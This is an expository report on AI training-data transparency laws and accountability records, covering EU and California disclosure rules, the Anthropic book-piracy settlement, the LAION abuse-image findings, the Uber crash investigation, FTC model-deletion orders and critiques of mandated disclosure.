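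In August, the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated editions they had used. Anyone can download an edition, so a newspaper that knew which one a developer had used could search it for its own articles. Other answers were noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse, even though the form includes a question about illegal content and LAION-5B had contained such images.

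OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a C+ summary. OpenAI completed it on 2 September, a day before the model went on sale in the EU. Some entries are useful. Publishers learn that the company's crawler is called GPTBot, a name they need in order to block it. ChatGPT users learn that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations, depending on their settings.

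Other entries are much less helpful. In the field for a list of domain names, OpenAI instead gives kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It could perhaps defend this by quoting the Commission's notice, which at one point describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", but website owners still cannot tell whether OpenAI copied their sites. The question about licences has two possible answers, yes and no, but OpenAI added a third, "Other", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. The date may refer to the age of the pages or to a collection that OpenAI acquired from someone else, but OpenAI does not explain it in the summary.

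### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then, but that its tone changed in the requests, where it assumed that companies had used the previous year to prepare their documents. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, had to answer extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

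The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests had two main subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published a training-content summary or had ignored informal questions.

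A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so companies have a stronger reason to be accurate when they answer the AI Office than when they fill in a vague public form. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or order a provider to take specific measures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

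The answers go to the AI Office, not to the public. If the office asks a developer for its list of scraped domains, a newspaper will benefit only if the office then makes the developer publish the list or the newspaper obtains it through a court.

### California's twelve questions

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, with exceptions for security, aircraft and national defence. The law covers the lender's chatbot but not its scoring model, which does not generate content. If the lender fine-tuned the chatbot's model for its customers, it could count as a developer and have to provide its own summary.

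The law requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve subjects. There is no official form, so each company can arrange its answers as it likes. The statute specifies no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

OpenAI wrote its summary of GPT-6 Astra for the EU, but comparing it with California's list reveals which facts the Californian law adds.

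| California's question | Answer in OpenAI's European summary |
|---|---|
| 1. Who are the sources or owners of the datasets? | Common Crawl by name, otherwise only kinds of source |
| 2. How do the datasets serve the system's purpose? | Partly, for example that professionals created data to improve help with office work |
| 3. How many data points are there, in general ranges? | The top band for text, images, audio and video |
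| 4. What types of data are there? | General descriptions, such as source code and technical documentation |
| 5. Do they include material under copyright, trademark or patent? | No direct answer |
| 6. Did the developer buy or license them? | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| 7. Do they include personal information? | Only that filters "reduce" it |
| 8. Do they include aggregate consumer information? | No answer |
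| 9. How did the developer clean or process them, and why? | Filters for quality and safety, and removal of duplicates |
| 10. When did the developer collect them? | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026; some other data up to August 2026 |
| 11. When did the developer first use them? | No answer |
| 12. Did the developer use synthetic data? | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models |

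California's fifth question, the most pointed of the twelve, is whether a company trained on protected works. The European form deals with copyright mainly through how a provider respected opt-outs, which a company can describe at length without ever confirming that it trained on such works. However, almost any large collection of web pages contains protected text, so a simple "yes" to California's question will rarely surprise anyone or help them identify a particular work.

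Anthropic's European summaries would also leave some of California's questions unanswered. The AI Accountability Lab credits the company with publishing a separate summary for each model, which makes differences between them visible. But the lab objects to Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves out when collection began and when Anthropic collected the rest. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude, and the lab found nothing in the company's summary about the sites it had scraped. California's first question appears to require that information, but a developer could argue that "publicly available websites" is detailed enough for a high-level summary, and the statute does not clearly rule this out.

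*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A summary might give her the name of a dataset and the period in which xAI collected it. She could then search the dataset if it is public, but the law does not entitle her to a list of works. Neither law requires a developer to explain why it rejected other data or how it judged quality. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticises this omission, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such policies often fall short of their aims.

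### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. One of its arguments concerns trade secrets. Competing developers use similar hardware and similar model designs, so much of a company's advantage can come from finding good data and cleaning them well. Rivals could copy those choices if they knew about them, and a secret has no value once it is public. xAI therefore argued that the law takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

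It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. American courts usually let governments require businesses to publish plain facts about their products, such as the ingredients in food, but they are stricter about other kinds of compelled speech. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a summary of training data resembles a list of ingredients. The comparison is stronger for people who want to know whether a product used their conversations or drawings than for someone choosing a chatbot, who may not be able to infer much about its quality from the number of training tokens.

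In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own only in general terms. It had not shown that its datasets were unusual or that it cleaned them differently from its competitors. The judge was also unconvinced that the information would be useless to consumers. xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision at a hearing on 18 November, and Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether California may enforce the law against xAI before the case is decided, so the case could continue whichever side wins the appeal.

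The state can reply that the statute requires a high-level summary and allows general ranges, so a developer can comply without publishing its methods. This reply has some support, because xAI has published a European summary for Grok 4.5 and can hardly treat the facts in it as secrets in California. xAI's argument is stronger for details that only California requires, such as when it first used each dataset, which might help a rival reconstruct the order of its experiments.

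The state's defence has a drawback for creators. If the law allows more general answers, it threatens trade secrets less, but the illustrator also learns less from those answers.

### Whether anyone could list every work

Another Californian bill, AB 412, would require developers to record the registered copyrighted works they use to train generative AI, giving creators a list that AB 2013 does not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill when the state Senate was considering it in June 2026. In an article republished on Techdirt, the group argued that the bill requires information that often does not exist.

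The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Some owners, such as software companies with private code, can register a work without depositing a copy that the public can see. Registered photographs also appear online alongside ones that are free for anyone to use, often without reliable labels. A developer with a billion images could record every file it used and still not know which ones to list as registered works. EFF also expects that only the largest companies could afford to try, which would protect them from smaller competitors.

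Creators who want a disclosure law answer that they cannot license their work or defend it in court without knowing who has used it. Currently, an author has to find evidence of copying from outside the company, even though the developer has the training files. Tests on a finished model are too unreliable to provide that evidence for a single book.

EFF's objection is more convincing against a duty to compile the full list in advance than against a duty to answer individual questions. An owner who asks about a book can supply both the text and the registration number, so the developer needs only to search its own data. This is feasible for text, since OLMoTrace already runs such searches. Images and edited copies are harder because the search would have to recognise near matches and would sometimes be wrong. The Commission recommends a narrower version, in which copyright holders can ask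 whether a provider scraped a particular website, but leaves the choice to providers.

In Europe, several of the best training data summaries came from small or publicly funded projects, which suggests that disclosure does not always favour the biggest developers. However, those projects filled in a short form about their sources and did not have to establish who owned the copyright in every page they used.

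## How courts and investigators have used the records

Writers and artists can sue a company if its public summary does not show whether it copied their work. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, which is called discovery, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. The AI Office does not publish the answers companies give it, but much of what they hand over in a lawsuit eventually appears in judges' published rulings.

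### Anthropic's book catalogues

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what their lawyers obtained. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections: Books3, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The co-founder who downloaded Books3 and Library Genesis knew they contained pirated copies, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. In 2024 the company started buying and scanning printed books instead, but it kept the pirated files.

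Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. This distinction depended on where each file came from, which nobody could have determined by examining the finished model, because a scanned novel and a pirated one contain the same words and a model would learn much the same from either.

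American judges can let a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, which makes a case far more expensive to lose. Anthropic opposed this, arguing that nobody could practicably identify millions of books and their owners. Its own files weakened that argument. Along with the LibGen and PiLiMi books, Anthropic had downloaded catalogues that gave each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN, and a hash of the file. This information was useful to Anthropic because training on several copies of the same book made its models perform worse. Its engineers compared the two collections before downloading from PiLiMi, and took only the two million books they did not already have.

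In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup left a jury to weigh an Anthropic employee's sworn testimony that the company had never relied on the LibGen catalogue to identify specific books. Anthropic's expert pointed to errors in the catalogue but would not estimate whether they affected more than 1% of it, and Alsup counted this against "the party possessing all the information". He allowed the case to proceed on behalf of the owners of LibGen and PiLiMi books, but not Books3 books, because the Books3 files came with too little information to identify titles and authors reliably. This excluded one of Johnson's books from the class claim, because Anthropic had pirated it only from Books3.

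Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Alsup ordered Anthropic to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs by 1 August 2025. The two sides agreed to settle later that month, with a trial due in December. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before legal fees and costs. The list has less than 7% as many entries as there were pirated copies, because it leaves out duplicates and includes only books with a timely copyright registration and either an ISBN or an Amazon number.

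The court approved the settlement in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, dated 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to an announcement that month on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025), but it kept the models. Owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but they can still sue over anything the models produce and over Anthropic's future conduct.

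These records were internal working files and messages between colleagues. A datasheet written for publication would probably have contained much less. Judge Alsup also lacked access to one potentially important record, a spreadsheet of the data mixes behind Anthropic's models, which the company had given the writers' lawyers and then taken back in April 2025. Since Anthropic had to prove fair use, Alsup held the resulting gaps against it. Anthropic still won the argument about training, and the ruling doesn't establish which books went into which model.

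### An open dataset and a closed one

Researchers could inspect LAION-5B without a lawsuit because the German non-profit LAION had published it as a list of links to images, with captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the images with databases of known child abuse material. An ordinary hash matches only identical files, so Thiel also used PhotoDNA, which gives similar fingerprints to an image and a resized copy of it. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not look at the images. They reported matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed them where it could.

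LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist, one day before publication. On 30 August 2024, LAION announced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, and reported removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found (LAION, 2024). Many of the other links probably no longer worked.

LAION was able to remove the entries for illegal images because in early 2023 it had computed a hash for each image in the dataset, to stop attackers from substituting false ones. It compared those hashes with more than 16 million supplied by child-protection groups, without opening any images. People who still hold the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which images are illegal.

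Other people could search LAION's dataset for other problems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in it, and LAION removed some of the photos.

Models already trained on the old data were harder to deal with. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but again called on companies to withdraw the affected models. Runway, an AI company, removed one widely used version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face in late August 2024. By then people had been downloading it for almost two years, and nobody can take back those copies.

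Amazon's training data are closed, so outsiders learned of a similar problem there only because the company reported it. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) describes how Amazon sent hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. Amazon had removed the images before training, but it gave the centre almost no information about where they came from. The centre called the reports "inactionable" because it could neither get the images taken down nor help the police find the children. Amazon replied that, because of how it had sourced the data, it did not have those details. Other AI companies' datasets are also closed, but the far fewer reports they sent had enough detail to act on, so missing provenance was a bigger obstacle to the centre than secrecy.

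Amazon (2026) later stated, in an April 2026 letter to the US senator Charles Grassley, that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and confirmed 4,376. It withdrew the other 99.6% as false alarms. It also gave the centre the web addresses it had for the confirmed images, so some of the missing provenance was recoverable. Both the original count and the confirmed count came from Amazon, and outsiders cannot repeat the scan. By contrast, when Stanford published its count for LAION-5B, LAION was able to run its own comparison and arrived at a figure of the same order.

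### The last six seconds before a crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode, with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that can subpoena evidence but cannot fine or prosecute anyone, investigated with Uber's cooperation. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the crash from the car's logs.

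| Seconds before impact | What the log recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected an object, which the software classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected it too; the software now classified it as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, and partly in the car's path |
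| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended and the car sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The log gives the sequence of events, but investigators needed information about Uber's design to explain it. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it failed to recognize that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Engineers had deliberately added the delay so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

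Other records concerned the organisation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and that it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A camera inside the car showed the operator repeatedly looking down towards a phone that was playing a video. Managers could have seen in such footage from earlier trips that operators were not watching the road, but they rarely reviewed it.

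The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

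In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted that report, a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Streetsblog SF (2019) noted that none of Uber's officials faced charges and that the company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A prosecutor would have found it much harder to build a criminal case against Uber, because the evidence concerned many decisions by many people, each of which might have looked tolerable by itself, while the evidence against the operator was a video of her own conduct.

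The board also recommended that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing such cars on public roads. NHTSA replied in writing (NHTSA, 2020) but had no obligation to adopt the recommendation.

### Orders to delete a model

Anthropic kept its models, but some companies have had to delete theirs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has settled several cases on the condition that the company delete the data it wrongly obtained and whatever it built from that data.

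| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Delete those photos, face data taken without consent, and face recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its weight-loss app for children collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million |
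| Rite Aid (2023) | Face recognition in its pharmacies wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Delete the images and any algorithms made with them, tell other companies to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years |

Such orders apply even to models built only partly on the data, and companies rarely keep that data separate. Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to make four new datasets. It used the resulting technology in its own app and in a service sold to businesses. To comply, it had to know which models had been trained on any of the four datasets, and which later models had started from those models' weights.

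Suppose the FTC finds that the lender's vendor used a fourth credit bureau's data without permission. If the vendor has a lineage graph, it might establish that three of its eleven models derive from that data, delete those three and keep selling the rest. Without a graph, it can either delete all eleven or swear that it has removed the affected models without knowing which they are. The FTC would have trouble catching a mistake, since tests on a finished model don't reliably show what data it learned from. The vendor should also keep the graph and the hashes after deleting the files, because they are its evidence that it complied and the means of finding borrowers whom the deleted models had refused.

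All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the limits of the FTC's power to order deletion. A company with a valuable model has more reason to fight such an order than Everalbum, which had already closed its app.

### Evidence under the new Product Liability Directive

Europeans have generally had much weaker rights than Americans to demand an opponent's documents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) narrows the gap for people harmed by defective products, including AI systems. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to apply it. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

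Suppose an AI system in an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose. She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over unexplained log files may not be enough.

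The directive then eases her burden of proof in several situations.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
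| The product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

If the manufacturer withholds the insulin pump's logs, the court will presume that the pump was defective. The patient must still show that the defect caused her injury, but the court may presume this too, because an overdose is typical of a faulty insulin pump. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it needs its own records to do so.

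The directive does not help a rejected loan applicant. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The European Commission proposed a companion law on AI liability that would have eased proof in a wider range of cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant must therefore rely on data protection, discrimination and consumer credit law, with whatever access to evidence her national courts allow.

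### Why a company might keep fewer records

A company's lawyer could conclude from the Anthropic case that keeping good records increases legal risk. The $1.5 billion settlement arose from the collections with good catalogues, not the one with poor information about its contents. If Anthropic had stored all seven million books as unlabelled text, the writers would have found it much harder to bring a group claim.

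A hypothetical example shows how rules of evidence can affect whether a company keeps its training records. A manufacturer facing a €1 million claim thinks the claimant has a 20% chance of winning without the records and a 35% chance with them. Keeping them raises its expected loss from €200,000 to €350,000, before storage costs. If courts presume a defect when the records are missing, and the claimant therefore wins 60% of the time without them, the expected loss without records rises to €600,000 and keeping them is cheaper. The presumption has this effect only if the company is more likely to lose with missing records than with damaging ones.

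A company usually has to decide what to record before it knows what the records will show. If it is confident about its data, it can expect the records to help its defence, so companies that suspect a problem or have never checked are the most tempted to keep no records.

Developers need some records for engineering, which limits how much they can leave undocumented. Anthropic had to recognise duplicate books to train good models, and a developer that cannot tell its dataset versions apart will struggle to fix its own mistakes. The records most at risk are those that no engineer needs, such as the terms on which someone obtained a file or a colleague's doubts about using it, and these are also the records that interest a court most. A company loses almost nothing by no longer writing them down, and it is hard to find out how often this happens because a record that nobody made leaves no trace.

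Courts can deal with deleted records more easily than with records that were never made. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company that lost them, if the company had a duty to preserve them and meant to deprive its opponent of them. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google in 2023, the judge told jurors they could assume this about internal chats that Google had failed to preserve. The rule does not apply to a company that never made the record, or that deleted it on a routine schedule before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

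The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap, because a manufacturer can only disclose evidence that it has. The preamble partly closes this gap. If EU or national law requires a product to be able to log its operation and the product cannot, this counts as breaking a safety rule, and the court presumes a defect. But the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems has not taken effect, so for now the presumption can apply only where another law requires logs, as EU vehicle rules do for new cars. Even once the duty applies, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far shorter than the ten years for which a manufacturer can generally be liable. A manufacturer that deletes its logs in the seventh month may be acting lawfully, but it could later lack the evidence to show that a pump worked correctly.

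Regulators can also treat the absence of records as a failing in itself. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often its system flagged the wrong person. Rite Aid could not use ignorance of the error rate as a defense, because the company should have measured it.

American accident law gives companies less reason to fear an investigation. Nobody can use the NTSB's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a company can help the board find the cause of a crash without having the report used against it in such a suit. The ban doesn't cover investigators' factual reports, such as the reconstruction from Uber's logs, so an injured person can still use those. An equivalent rule for AI accidents would need the same exception, because otherwise a company could keep its logs from the people it had harmed by handing them to an investigator.

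## Critics of accountability through transparency, and the replies

The writers who sued Anthropic and the investigators of the Uber crash could make a company hand over its records. Most transparency laws make companies publish information and rely on customers, journalists or applicants to act on it, without giving them the power to demand records. Critics have attacked this approach for well over a decade, mostly with evidence from older disclosure laws on home loans, food and restaurant kitchens. New York City has since tried it on AI hiring tools, and researchers have studied the results.

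### Seeing a fault without being able to correct it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), questioned the assumption that people who can look inside a system will understand it and can then control it. A rejected loan applicant who reads the lender's whole scoring model might not understand it, might understand it but have nobody to complain to, or might be studying a version that the lender has since retrained. Ananny and Crawford add that people may become more cynical when an abuse continues after everyone knows about it. They also doubt that the software is the right place to look, because outcomes depend on staff and institutions as well as code.

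Better records address part of this criticism. If a lender keeps old versions of its model, a rejected applicant's lawyer can study the version used to assess her application. A lineage record covers the people involved as well as the code. But the applicant still needs a forum to hear her complaint, which records can't provide.

People can sometimes force a change without a formal forum. In 2020, families in England got the government to drop an exam-grading algorithm. There were many of them, they were harmed at the same time, and they could vote. People rejected by a lender have less leverage because they are scattered and mostly don't know about each other, and the lender doesn't need their votes.

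Disclosure can also replace reform. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argued in *Transparency-Washing in the Digital Age* (2021) that technology companies promote transparency because it distracts from harder questions, such as how much power they should have. For example, a lender could publish a long report about its model while lobbying against any limit on using postcodes. Another legal scholar, Evelyn Douek, used the phrase "transparency theater" in an article on content moderation on social media, and Orr applies it to the vague summaries of training data that AI companies have published.

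The argument that transparency rules displace other reforms is hard to test, because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have passed instead. The EU's AI Act counts against a simple version of the argument, since it both requires disclosures and bans some uses of AI. New York's hiring law fits the argument better, because it made employers publish how their tools treated different groups but set no limit on the differences. Older discrimination law still applied, however.

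### Rights and notices that few people can use

Writing about the GDPR in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy". A right to an explanation gives people less power than it appears to, because most lack the time, money or expertise to use it. The right also covers only a person's own case, whereas discrimination usually becomes visible when someone compares many cases. Edwards and Veale expected more from duties that apply before anyone suffers harm, such as impact assessments and certification.

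CK, whose dispute with Dun & Bradstreet reached the EU's Court of Justice, carried this burden. Six years after first winning in court, she was still trying to get a usable explanation, and few people would persist that long. But the ruling in her case guides courts across the EU, so people who never sue may get better explanations. A right that hardly anyone uses can still be worth having, though it is a poor way to discover problems that nobody has noticed.

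In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure rarely helps its readers in any field, because so much has to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must state them clearly, and people must notice them, understand them and act on them. If each of these five steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Shorter documents don't solve the problem, because people receive so many and because a simple summary of a complicated choice leaves out things that matter.

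Shen and colleagues write that Americans who take out a federal home loan face 50 different disclosure forms, and that these forms have not curbed predatory lending.

This evidence mostly concerns documents for ordinary consumers. A loan applicant will not read a vendor's training-content summary, but it may be enough if a few experts do. The AI Accountability Lab has already graded 64 such summaries, so a newspaper or corporate customer does not have to grade them itself. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure laws for such intermediaries, including journalists, academics and nonprofits. It is still unclear who would pay them, and even an expert can do little with a summary that contains almost no information.

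### What each purpose requires

Orr doubts that even a complete list of training data would be enough, because it would show what a developer used but not why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers. Outsiders do not know how these find new pages or which they collect first, and a list of domains would not tell them. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, heavily linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr also objects that documentation written afterwards makes a messy process look like a tidy sequence of steps, which hides the moments when somebody could have decided differently.

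The reasons in a datasheet matter because a regulator can dispute them. The lender's datasheet explains why the data leave out rejected applicants, and a regulator might object that the lender could have estimated whether those applicants would have repaid. If the datasheet gave only the number of loans, the regulator would have no reasoning to dispute.

But many people need facts rather than reasons. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her book does not need to know how the company thinks about data quality, and LAION could remove illegal images from its dataset because it had their hashes. Facts are also easier to check than reasons, which a company can invent later unless it records them at the time, as Brandes recommends. Orr's argument therefore supports keeping records of reasons in addition to lists of facts.

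Shen and colleagues offer a way to sort out such claims by asking what each purpose requires. They distinguish two broad levels of disclosure. At the first, a developer only describes its data, which can mean describing the dataset itself, such as its size and sources, or the supply chain behind it, such as licences, consent and labellers' pay. At the second, the developer gives some access to the data. The narrowest form of access lets someone submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. A developer can also provide a sample or the whole dataset.

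| What someone wants to do | Least disclosure needed | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that was not trained on personal data | Description of the dataset | Users have no comprehensive test |
| Find out whether a model was trained on their own data | Yes-or-no query | Users can see whether the model reveals the data, but cannot rule out that the developer used them |
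| Find out whether a developer used a particular book | Yes-or-no query | Checking the answer requires the training data |
| Judge whether the data represent the population | Large random sample, or everything | An auditor must still confirm that the developer trained on these data and no others |
| Choose a service that pays its data workers fairly | Description of the supply chain | Consumers cannot check at present |

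Comparing these needs with current laws reveals what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. Lawmakers say they want to protect copyright and personal data, but the laws mostly require descriptions, and none of the laws studied lets people make a yes-or-no query.

To check whether training data include a text, a developer has to decide what counts as including it. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, as OLMoTrace does. People can also wrongly infer that a text was included, because language models can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it. Even full access to the data would not settle every question, such as whether a model treats groups fairly. A developer can give extra weight to examples from a minority group, so a model may be fair even if its data are unrepresentative, and representative data do not guarantee fairness.

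### Food labels as a model for AI

People who want more disclosure about AI often cite nutrition labels as the model. Shen and colleagues examined how well American food labels work and found a large gap between what the law requires and what anyone makes companies do, which they call an enforcement gap.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture share responsibility for labels but define some claims differently. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, the labels on 48% of products misstated vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Under federal law, competitors can sue over labels but consumers cannot. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled as pomegranate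 juice while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims.

AI companies would be harder to police than food companies, because few public agencies have staff who understand training data, while the FDA employs many scientists who understand food. Disclosure can also cost a company more than silence, so a developer with something to hide may reasonably prefer to pay the penalty for not disclosing. California's law on training data can bring a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion.

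An accurate disclosure may still change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. For a disclosure to have an effect, readers must understand it and have a better product to switch to, and the resulting pressure must lead companies to improve the right thing. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly make the true but useless statement that all its datasets may contain personal and copyrighted material. Switching is also difficult because developers trained most leading models on as much of the internet as they could collect.

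Food labels have a better record than this suggests, though. Since 2006 American labels have had to state how much trans fat a product contains, and manufacturers reformulated many products to lower the figure. Government researchers found that trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Some cities also banned it in restaurants, so labels don't explain the whole decline. Still, shoppers who never read a label probably ate less trans fat because manufacturers knew that others would read it. Conditions were unusually favorable for labeling, since laboratories could measure trans fat and manufacturers could buy other oils.

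Enforcement can also improve. Shen and colleagues see signs that Mexico enforces its food labeling rules more strictly than the United States does. The American record is therefore stronger evidence that underfunded enforcement fails than that labels cannot work.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit on their website, and tell applicants about the tool.

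The audits compare groups by sex and race. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not forbid a low one.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study counted 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices to applicants. Employers supplied two of the audits when the researchers wrote to them.

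These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. A tool is covered only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Of two companies using the same software, only one may have to publish an audit. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

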